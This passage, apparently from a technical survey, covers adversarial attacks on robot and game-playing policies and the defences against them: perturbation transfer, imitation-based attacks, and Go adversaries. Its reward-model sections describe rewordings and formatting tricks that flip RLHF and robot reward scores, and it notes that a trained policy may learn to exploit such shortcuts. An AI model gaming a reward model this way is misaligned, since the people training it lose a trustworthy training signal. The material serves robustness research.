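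This asymmetry fits the transfer formula from Demontis and colleagues. At any one input, the angle between the two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so if attacks transfer better one way than the other, this suggests that the target in that direction is more fragile. But the formula describes gradient attacks on single decisions, so it is only an analogy here.

A simpler explanation is that the A2C policy may hop differently from the PPO policy. The bad states for PPO lie close to the PPO policy's path, and the A2C policy might fall from states there even if nobody had perturbed them. Starting the A2C policy from unperturbed states on that path would test this, but the reported ratios include no such control. The attack also moves the robot itself in the simulator, and the policy observes the new state correctly. The results are therefore better evidence about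 physical disturbances than about false observations.

### Transfer between cloned policies

Kalra and colleagues measured perturbation transfer in the most detail. They used three simulated tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark for robot arms: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drinks can into a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). Each policy receives images from one camera in front of the arm and another on its wrist. The attacker adds a universal perturbation of at most 16 out of 256 brightness levels to these images and leaves the arm's own position readings unchanged.

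The five BC algorithms produce actions in different ways. Vanilla BC predicts a single action and minimises its squared error. LSTM-GMM keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a mixture of plausible actions. Implicit BC scores candidate actions and searches for the best. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions. VQ-BET is a transformer that predicts codes for short stretches of movement, which a decoder turns into actions. In each case the attacker raises the loss that the algorithm used in training.

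With full access to the weights, the attack had these effects on the percentage of successful trials:

| Algorithm | Lift, clean → attacked | Can, clean → attacked | Square, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| Implicit BC | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
| VQ-BET | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

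Kalra and colleagues conclude that implicit policies, in which they include Diffusion Policy, are more robust than the older explicit ones. Only the results on Lift support this. Implicit BC hardly works on the other two tasks even without an attack, and under attack, Diffusion Policy collapses on both as completely as vanilla BC. On Lift, the standard deviations for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET under attack are about 35 percentage points, so the difference between them means little.

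The result for implicit BC on Lift is still striking. Kalra and colleagues suggest that training against many sampled alternatives gives it some redundancy. In Diffusion Policy, the fixed perturbation shifts every denoising step consistently. The attack on implicit BC may also have been weak, because it follows the gradient of the training loss while the policy picks its action through a separate search that uses no gradients. An attack aimed at that search might do better, so the 69% is an upper limit on how well the policy would do against a stronger attacker.

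Each transfer test applied a perturbation crafted on one policy to another policy, the target. When the two policies used the same algorithm, they came from separate training runs. Each cell below gives the target's success rate in per cent, first on Can and then on Square. Implicit BC is not included as a target because its success rate is close to zero on both tasks even without an attack.

| Source of the perturbation | Vanilla BC | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
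|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 72 / 64 | 83 / 41 | 99 / 96 | 93 / 68 |
| Vanilla BC | 2 / 7 | 48 / 4 | 31 / 93 | 91 / 47 |
| LSTM-GMM | 24 / 47 | 48 / 0 | 61 / 89 | 83 / 41 |
| Implicit BC | 47 / 63 | 57 / 1 | 88 / 90 | 84 / 41 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1 / 4 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 50 / 22 |
| VQ-BET | 46 / 43 | 52 / 1 | 50 / 87 | 30 / 10 |

On Can and Square, perturbations transfer between policies beyond the effect of random noise, often strongly. Vanilla BC's success rate on Can is 72% under random noise but 1% under a perturbation crafted on Diffusion Policy. Noise alone could explain much of the paper's 88% reduction on Lift, but far less of its headline reductions of 99% on Can and 100% on Square.

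On Lift, by contrast, perturbations carry over poorly, even between policies trained with the same algorithm. When the perturbation comes from a different algorithm, every target except LSTM-GMM, which noise also damages, keeps at least 93% of its success rate under noise. Vanilla BC drops to 7% when the attacker has its exact weights, but only to 77% when the attacker uses another vanilla BC policy. For Diffusion Policy the figures are 47% and 97%, and for VQ-BET 41% and 100%. The full-access attacks on Lift seem to have exploited details of individual trained networks that a surrogate does not share.

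Part of the difference between tasks probably comes from the tasks themselves. A gripper that arrives a centimetre off can still lift a cube but will not get a nut over a rod, so the same change in the policy's actions lowers the success rate more on Square than on Lift. Measuring how far each perturbation moves the target's actions would help distinguish larger changes in the actions from harder tasks, which success rates alone cannot do.

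Diffusion Policy is the strongest source for nearly every target. On Can, its perturbations do more damage to LSTM-GMM than those from another LSTM-GMM policy, which breaks the pattern that Huang and colleagues saw in Atari. But perturbations from other algorithms do little damage to Diffusion Policy on Square, where it succeeds in 87% to 93% of trials, compared with 96% under noise. As with Hopper, a good source is not necessarily an easy target. Diffusion Policy may be a strong source because its loss averages over many noise levels, which could make its gradient smoother and more general, but nobody has tested this.

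Implicit BC never completes Square, yet a perturbation crafted on it cuts the success rate of LSTM-GMM from 41% under noise to 1%, and that of VQ-BET from 68% to 41%. The attacker apparently does not need a competent surrogate. The perturbation may mainly disrupt the visual features that the networks extract, since the five algorithms share an encoder design. However, each algorithm trains the encoder along with the rest of the policy, so the final weights may differ. The same perturbation also does nothing to vanilla BC, so a shared encoder cannot be the whole explanation.

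### Behavioural cloning against inverse reinforcement learning

There are far fewer comparisons of BC with IRL. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, trained three models on recordings of real traffic at junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany: a BC model with an ordinary feedforward network, a BC model with a transformer, and a GAIL-style model, which they count as IRL. The GAIL-style policy has the same network as the first BC model, so the architecture cannot explain a difference between those two.

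Each model's input is a list of 97 numbers rather than an image. The numbers describe the car's motion, its position in the lane and the ten nearest road users, and the model predicts a path over the next 20 time steps. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.05 in total. The PGD attack does this in ten steps of 0.01, each in the direction that most increases the error of the predicted path.

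Without an attack, all the final positions were within 0.1 metres of the recorded ones. FGSM raised the error at the end of the path to about 1.9 metres in every case but one, where the GAIL-style model was off by 3 metres. The final errors under PGD, in metres, were larger:

| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, feedforward | 5.3 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
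| BC, transformer | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| GAIL-style | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Mohan and colleagues describe the models' robustness profiles as markedly different, but the averages of their per-crossing results are almost identical. The GAIL-style model does worse than its BC counterpart at one crossing, the same at another and better at the third.

This is weaker evidence about IRL than it seems, because all three models minimise a supervised loss on the recorded paths. The GAIL-style model adds a discriminator to that loss, so it is closer to a cloned policy with an extra training signal than to a policy trained by RL on an inferred reward. One would therefore expect the three models to give similar results.

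The attack budget is also hard to interpret, since the features have different units and nobody rescaled them. If the units are the usual metric ones, a change of 0.05 in speed is negligible, but a change of 0.05 in lane curvature makes a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attacker can also alter the entries that mark whether a road user exists, which should only be 0 or 1.

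Finally, the test is open loop. The researchers ran the models live in an Audi Q8, but the predictions never steered it. An error of 8 metres on a predicted path might therefore overstate the danger, because a car that steers by its own predictions makes a new one many times a second, or understate it, because a cloned policy's errors can compound.

In the experiment, one attack method worked on both kinds of model. Mohan and colleagues computed each perturbation on the model they were attacking, so their results do not show whether a perturbation crafted on a BC policy would also fool a GAIL-style one.

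### Attacks that imitate the victim

An attacker without the weights can watch the policy act, train a copy, and use the copy to craft attacks on the original. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tried this on CartPole, a simple task in which a policy keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. They imitated policies trained with DQN, A2C and PPO2, crafted FGSM perturbations on each imitation, and showed the perturbed observations to the original policy. The table gives the average number of steps, in an episode of 500, at which the original policy changed its action.

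| Victim | 5,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

More observations give a better copy, whose perturbations carry over more often. But the table omits how many perturbations fooled the copy, so it gives no transfer rate. It also has no row for random noise, and it counts changed actions rather than lost reward.

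In a second experiment in the same paper, the attacker used RL to train a separate policy that decided when to interfere. Each time it interfered, it forced the action with the lowest value by the copy's estimates. In CartPole, between 6 and 11 interventions per episode lowered the victim's score by around 490 of a possible 500 points. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every attempt to force an action would succeed, so this result measures how much good timing helps the attacker, not how well any real perturbation works.

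The copying method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, is a hybrid of imitation learning and RL. It learns from the victim's rewards as well as its actions, and then continues with ordinary RL in a replica of the environment. A copy made by behavioural cloning alone would be a cleaner test of whether attacks transfer from an imitation learner to an RL policy.

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, use imitation learning to train an attacker that makes the victim copy someone else, rather than one that copies the victim. An attacker trying to lower a car's reward would try to make it crash, but this attacker might make the car slow down at a particular crossing and create a traffic jam, which could reduce the car's reward only slightly.

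The attacker is itself a policy, $\nu$. It sees the true state $s$ and picks a false state $\hat s$ within the allowed distance, and the victim $\pi$ then acts on the false state. Together they behave like a single policy:

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a\mid s)=\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid\hat s).$$

The attacker wants this combined policy to match a set of demonstrations. Normally an imitation learner would improve the policy by following gradients through it, but without the victim's weights that is impossible. Yamabe and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the victim as part of the environment. The attacker's "action" is the false state, and the environment responds with

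$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

A GAIL discriminator compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations and supplies a reward, which any standard RL algorithm can use to train the attacker. In the strictest version, the attacker sees only the states that follow the victim's actions, not the actions themselves. It still needs to run the victim many times with false observations of its choosing, which the owner of a real system might notice or prevent.

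Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated robot arm, with victims trained to do the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attacker had 20 demonstrations and could shift each input by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Under attack, a victim trained to open a window earned 3,962 points for closing it, compared with 947 under random noise and 4,543 for a policy trained to close windows. The attack mostly failed in the reverse direction, where a victim trained to close a window earned only 566 points for opening it, compared with 322 under noise. They attribute such failures to the large difference between what the victim does and what the attacker wants.

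They also ran a version of PGD that used the victim's weights to push the victim's action, at each step separately, towards the attacker's target policy. It earned less than the imitation attack on all ten tasks, though only slightly less on one or two. On the window-closing task it reached only 1,666 points. Planning ahead seems to have helped more than knowing the weights, which suggests that step-by-step gradient attacks may understate what an attacker that plans ahead could do to a policy. This advantage may not extend to camera images, where Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that learned attackers are less effective.

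Their work adapts an algorithm for learning from demonstrations to attack RL policies. The attacker is trained against one victim, so its success is not evidence that the same false observations would mislead another policy.

### Reward models and reworded text

A chat model trained with RLHF or DPO observes text, and people can write prompts that make it behave in ways its training was meant to prevent. In RLHF, the reward model's input can also be perturbed. If harmless changes of wording alter its scores, the policy learns from the wrong signal. Text has no natural equivalent of $\epsilon$, so researchers usually require that the change preserve the meaning, or at least not change which response is better.

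*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to pairs of responses from an existing benchmark and tested whether ten leading reward models still preferred the right one. Some changes were paraphrases or typing errors. Others were more artificial, such as putting quotation marks around the text or adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code. Accuracy fell for both large and small models, sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a numerical score, the best one lost its lead on 18 of the 28 changes.

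One reward model apparently relied partly on a box around the answer to identify correct solutions to mathematics problems. In the original problems, the correct solution always had its answer in a box, and the wrong one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

Paraphrasing did less damage than these figures suggest. It lowered the accuracy of a reward model they trained in the ordinary way by 5 percentage points each on ordinary chat and reasoning, 7 on harder chat and 12 on safety. The other changes lowered it by 16 points on ordinary chat and 22 on reasoning. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so a few may have altered the meaning.

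Wu and colleagues showed that one fixed set of edits can harm many reward models, much as a universal perturbation can harm several policies. They designed the edits by hand and did not tailor them to any model, so the results may understate what an attacker could do. In RLHF, training pushes the policy towards whatever text scores highly, so the policy may learn to exploit a formatting shortcut even without an outside attacker.

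Some robotics engineers now give a general vision-language model a video of a robot and a written goal, and use the model's score as the reward. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept the video fixed and reworded the goal. They used 2,390 real robot trajectories and 21,673 paraphrases, which they filtered with three language models. Human judges checked a sample of 169 paraphrases that passed the filter and found that only 1 had changed the meaning. The reward models score progress from 1 to 5, and Jeung and colleagues count 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success.

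They report two rates that are easy to confuse. The flip rate is the share of paraphrases that turn a failure into a success, or the reverse, compared with the original wording. The score crossing rate is the share of trajectories for which at least one paraphrase gives failure and at least one gives success. The flip rate is closer to what happens with an arbitrary rewording, and the crossing rate to what someone could achieve by choosing the wording. These are the results for the most demanding paraphrases, which turn a description of an action into a description of its outcome or the reverse:

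| Reward model | Flip rate | Score crossing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| RoboReward-8B | 4% | 11% |
| RoboReward-4B | 5% | 9% |

With about nine paraphrases per trajectory, even a modest flip rate gives an attacker a good chance of finding one that works. Larger models were not reliably steadier than smaller ones from the same family. The two RoboReward models, trained specifically to score robot trajectories, were much steadier than most general models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fairly close. Some of their advantage may come from familiarity, because the team that built the RoboReward models also produced the collection that supplied the benchmark's trajectories.

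Jeung and colleagues also tested whether the instability affects the choice of behaviour by using the reward models to pick the best of several recorded trajectories. Trajectories picked using models with fewer contradictions showed more real progress, even where the models' average errors were similar. They did not train a policy on the unstable rewards, so they did not measure the effect on a robot that learns from them.

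## Defences against perturbed observations

A false observation can still cause harm after it has passed, so a defence has to protect the return of a whole episode as well as single decisions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets out a model of this problem that several later defences build on.

### The state-adversarial decision process

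The model adds an attacker to the Markov decision process. For each true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ contains the states that the attacker may show to the policy, usually all states within distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. The attacker picks a state $\nu(s)$ from this set, and the policy chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the environment's next state still depends on $s$. For example, a car whose GPS is off by a metre plans from the wrong position but moves from its true one.

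For a fixed policy, the value of each state under the strongest attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\right].$$

Applying this equation repeatedly to any initial guess leads to the right values, so in a small problem an engineer can work out exactly how badly a policy could do.

Finding the best policy is harder when an attacker can misreport the state. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the attacker reduces that policy's reward to zero while a random policy still earns some. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, so a defender may have to accept less reward from some states to earn more from others.

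They can, however, bound the damage:

$$\max_s\left[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right).$$

If no allowed perturbation changes the policy's action probabilities much, an attacker cannot push the policy's value far below $V$, its value without an attack. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures the change in action probabilities. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions.

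The constant $\alpha$ is $2\left[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]$ times the largest possible reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no attack could reduce the return by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only when perturbations change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. Reducing that change tightens the bound, but the bound rarely gives engineers a useful guarantee.

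### Penalising sensitivity

Total variation is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with something larger that is easier to handle, using $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Policies for simulated robots often choose actions from a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ comes from the network and whose covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, scaled by $\Sigma$. This gives the penalty

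$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\left(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\right)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\right),$$

which they add to the usual RL loss with an adjustable weight. The sum runs over states that the policy has visited, although the bound concerns the worst state anywhere. For DQN, a similar penalty tries to keep the same action's value highest for every observation in $B(s)$.

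The maximum inside the penalty is hard to find. The gradient is zero at $\hat s=s$, so ordinary gradient ascent cannot move from that point. Adding random noise to the gradient steps gets around this and finds a bad observation, though it may not be the worst. Convex relaxation instead replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simple upper and lower bounds, then uses them to compute an upper bound on the maximum. Reducing this upper bound limits how large the maximum can be. The bound is also a certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation can change the action by more than a stated amount.

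In Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1 level in 255 took an ordinary DQN policy from a perfect score of 21 to the minimum, −21. A policy trained with the penalty still scored 21 under attack. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the attack cut the ordinary policy's reward from 5,271 to 884 and the best penalised policy's reward from 6,624 to 6,074.

Zhang and colleagues also tried plain adversarial training, which attacks the policy while it learns. On Humanoid, attacking half of the training steps produced a policy that earned a reward of only 234 even without an attack. A policy attacked from the start probably rarely reaches the states where it could learn to walk.

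### Training against a learned adversary

A policy can remain vulnerable even if its network is smooth. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a grid-world policy that looks up its actions in an exact table and uses no neural network. An attacker who reports a neighbouring square instead of the true one can repeatedly steer this policy into a trap. Neighbouring squares sometimes require different actions, and a policy that ignored the difference would never reach its goal.

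They instead train the policy against an adversary that also learns. First they freeze the policy, treat it as part of the environment, and use RL to train the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the policy's. (Yamabe and colleagues' imitation attack has the same structure with a different reward.) Then they freeze the adversary, train the policy against it, and repeat.

When the adversary is fixed, a single observation no longer identifies the state, but a sequence of observations can help identify it. For example, a GPS reading that jumps back and forth across a river is probably false. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a recurrent network to give the policy a memory. The table shows rewards without an attack and under the strongest of six types of attack.

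| Robot | No defence | Smoothness penalty | Learned adversary and memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

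Combining the learned adversary with the penalty works best under attack on all four robots, though its lead on Walker2d is negligible. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, the learned adversary alone helps much less than the penalty.

The penalty reduces normal reward by about half on HalfCheetah and about a quarter on Ant. The 2020 paper stressed that robust training could improve performance even without an attacker, but it did not in these two cases. The penalty did increase reward on Ant in that paper, but with a different RL algorithm, DDPG, whose undefended policy earned only 1,487, so smoothing may help a poorly trained policy but limit a good one.

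Training against a learned adversary gives no guarantee, since it shows only that the policy withstood the attacks tried so far. A stronger attack can still lower the policy's reward. The penalised Ant policy, for example, earned 3,412 under the strongest attack from the 2020 paper but only 2,511 under the learned adversary.

### Guarantees from random noise

Certificates avoid this problem, but they can be far too cautious. The 2020 paper reports the share of actions that provably cannot change under any allowed perturbation. For a Pong policy trained with the penalty and PGD, the share was zero, even though the policy got a perfect score under attack. The network was hard to analyse, so the zero does not show that the policy was easy to fool.

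Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network. The engineer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy receives it. An attacker who shifts the observation by $\delta$ only moves the centre of this cloud of noise. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and any policy has to behave similarly on both. Suppose the car brakes with probability $p$ under the noise alone. Under any attack with $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$, it still brakes with probability at least

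$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If $p$ is 95% and $\epsilon$ equals $\sigma$, the guarantee is 74%.

The same argument covers a whole drive if $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, $\epsilon$ limits the total change over all steps, and the attacker chooses the changes in advance. An attacker who reacts to events during the drive requires a more careful proof.

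The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Changing each of an Atari policy's 28,224 inputs by 1/255 moves the observation a Euclidean distance of about 0.66. Even with noise of 0.2 per pixel, which would be plainly visible, a probability of 95% is then only guaranteed to stay above 5% for a single observation. Hopper has only 11 inputs, and changing each by the limit of 0.075 gives a distance of about 0.25, so noise of the same size would keep the guarantee at 74% for one step.

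### Which defences suit a cloned policy

Behavioural cloning has no reward and no simulator, which rules out some of these defences.

| Defence | What it needs | Direct use in BC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary | Rewards and an environment to practise in | No |
| Smoothness penalty | The policy and a set of observations | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | A policy that works on noisy observations | Yes, but certifying a whole task takes trial runs |

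IRL and GAIL both learn a reward and normally have an environment, so an engineer could use either to train a policy against a learned adversary. But the adversary would be trained to lower the learned reward, and it might find observations that do this by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing real harm.

For BC, the penalty simply joins the cloning loss:

$$\min_\theta\;-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\kappa\sum_{s\in\mathcal{D}}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right).$$

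The weight $\kappa$ sets how much smoothness counts. The bound on lost return also carries over, because its proof does not depend on how the policy was trained. But the sum covers only states in the recordings. Compounding errors can take a cloned car to other states, where the penalty never applied and a perturbation might still change its actions a lot.

Fischer, Mirman and Vechev (2019) tested a related defence on policies trained by imitation. They trained a second network to predict the actions of a DQN policy, using a certified defence designed for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues include the results as a baseline. In Freeway, the imitator scored 32.9 without an attack and 32.5 under attack, while a DQN policy trained with the penalty and PGD scored 33.9 and 23.7. In BankHeist, the imitator kept most of its score under attack, but it scored only 239 without one, compared with 1,245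 for the penalised policy. The imitator also faced a weaker attack, with 4 gradient steps instead of 10. So a defence designed for classifiers can protect a policy trained by imitation, at least when the demonstrator is another network.

Plain adversarial training may also be worth retrying in behavioural cloning. In RL, the attack disrupts the collection of training data, but a cloned policy learns from a fixed dataset. The engineer can therefore perturb each recorded observation and keep the original action as its label without losing any data.

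Newer robot policies are harder to protect. Diffusion Policy has no simple formula for its action probabilities, so the penalty would need a substitute, such as the change in the output of its denoising network. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and usually learn from demonstrations. They are so large that searching for the worst perturbation at every training step would take a lot of computation.

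### Protecting the early steps

All these defences assume that the attacker wants to lower the policy's reward. A defender who faces an imitation attack does not know which behaviour to prepare for, so Yamabe and colleagues looked for a limit that holds whatever the attacker wants. If the attacker's reward is at most $\bar R$ per step and $G$ is the total (discounted) reward that the attack adds, then

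$$\left(\frac{G}{\sqrt2\,\bar R}\right)^2\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

The right-hand side adds up how much the attack changes the policy's actions at each step, so a smoothness penalty helps against any target behaviour. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives early steps more weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a change at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start, and a change at step 500 counts less than 1% as much.

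This makes sense because an early mistake affects everything that follows. But part of the effect comes from discounting the attacker's reward, and an attacker who wants a crash in the tenth minute of a drive may not care that the crash comes late.

Yamabe and colleagues multiply the penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the policy can respond more sharply later in the episode. They test the defence on the same robot-arm tasks as their attack. The table shows the attacker's reward from the best of six attacks, so lower values are better for the defender.

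| Attacker's aim | No defence | Learned adversary | Uniform penalty | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 485 | 482 |
| Open the tap | 3,031 | 4,383 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Unlock the door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 787 | 691 |
| Close the drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4 | 4,860 |

Training against a reward-lowering adversary hardly helped on these four tasks, and it may have made things worse on the tap task. That defence did not transfer from one attacker's goal to another, even though the learning method and type of perturbation stayed the same. Both penalties worked much better.

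The discounted penalty raised performance without an attack by an average of 28% over the uniform penalty. It protected the policy except on the drawer task, where the attack succeeded almost completely. The uniform penalty stopped the attack there, but Yamabe and colleagues note that it greatly reduced the policy's performance on its own task. Without an attack, the policy scored 2,156 with the uniform penalty and 4,237 with the discounted one. Excluding the drawer task, the average gain falls to about 21%.

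The discounted penalty also reduces performance on some tasks. On the two door tasks, its policies scored about 24% lower on average than the policies Yamabe and colleagues trained for the attacker to imitate. On the other eight tasks, the gap was only about 3%. The method does not provide a certified guarantee of robustness.

### Resistance to one change and not another

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, asked whether policies trained to resist perturbations also resist ordinary changes to an image, such as blur, compression artefacts, a slight rotation or a change in brightness. An attacker can make these changes without knowing anything about the policy. Korkmaz compared a standard DQN policy for Atari games with two robust ones, one trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty and the other with RADIAL, which computes upper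 and lower bounds on action values under attack and penalises overlaps between them.

Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more robust policies than adversarial training. The results at fixed settings do not show this, because almost every change to the image ruined all three policies. When the image was rotated by 1.4 degrees in BankHeist, each policy lost at least 99% of its score. Blur was an exception that favoured a robustly trained policy. In BankHeist, the policy trained with the penalty lost 0.3% of its score under blur, while the ordinary policy lost 98%.

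Korkmaz bases this conclusion on tests that varied the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 levels, apparently out of 255, made the robust policies collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari policies against changes of 1 level, so even the smallest of these shifts lies outside $B(s)$, and the results do not contradict any guarantee. But one would not expect robust training to make a policy worse just outside that set.

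Korkmaz argues that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them may leave a policy more exposed to broad changes such as brightness. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes certified adversarial training as limiting how well policies generalise.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the defenders show large gains against the perturbations they trained for, while Korkmaz shows that these gains can come with new weaknesses elsewhere. A robot's camera will certainly encounter changes in brightness, even if nobody ever attacks it, so anyone adding a smoothness penalty to a cloned policy should test the policy under brightness changes as well as attacks.

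### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, both players see the whole board, so an attacker cannot falsify what a program observes. But an opponent's legal moves influence which positions the program must evaluate. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents, which they called adversarial policies, to exploit simulated humanoid robots in this way. Those robots were below human level, so their defeats might have reflected a general lack of skill.

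Wang, Gleave and colleagues ruled out that explanation by attacking KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires access to the network's outputs but not its weights.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo. The same adversary loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. People can learn to carry out this "cyclic" attack and can easily teach novices to defend against it.

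The attack also works against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues found that a trained adversary transfers much less well than the method used to train it. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against a new program built on a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A version trained further against that program won 78%, even though the program was searching far more deeply than before.

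Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, one of which was the transformer. The second, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from hand-written cyclic positions. For the third, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. They then tested each defended program against adversaries that were newly trained or trained further. In the table, "visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move; 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

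| Defence | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | New cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
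| Nine rounds of training | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other successful adversaries used variations on the ring that look minor to a human player. KataGo learned to beat the versions it had encountered but apparently did not learn how to beat ring attacks in general.

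The defences made attacks require more computing, and deeper search helped against some attacks. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But a new adversary that had seen none of the earlier rounds still won most of its games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program.

A smoothness penalty would probably not help here, because the rings are real positions far from normal play rather than small changes to familiar ones. The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never encounter a strange but effective strategy.

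If so, a program that learned by copying recorded games might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues mention one such program, which a team led by Wu built in 2024 from convolutional and transformer layers. It judged cyclic positions better than a convolutional program of similar size but was still vulnerable. If the recordings included games by other Go programs, it may have learned the same weakness from them.

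### Adversarial training of reward models

In RLHF, the policy being trained is a little like the opponent in Go, since it can produce any text that exploits the reward model's errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use RL to look for bad responses that score well, before the real training begins. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking language model with the reward

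$$r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y)\quad\text{whenever}\quad r_1(x,y)>T(x),$$

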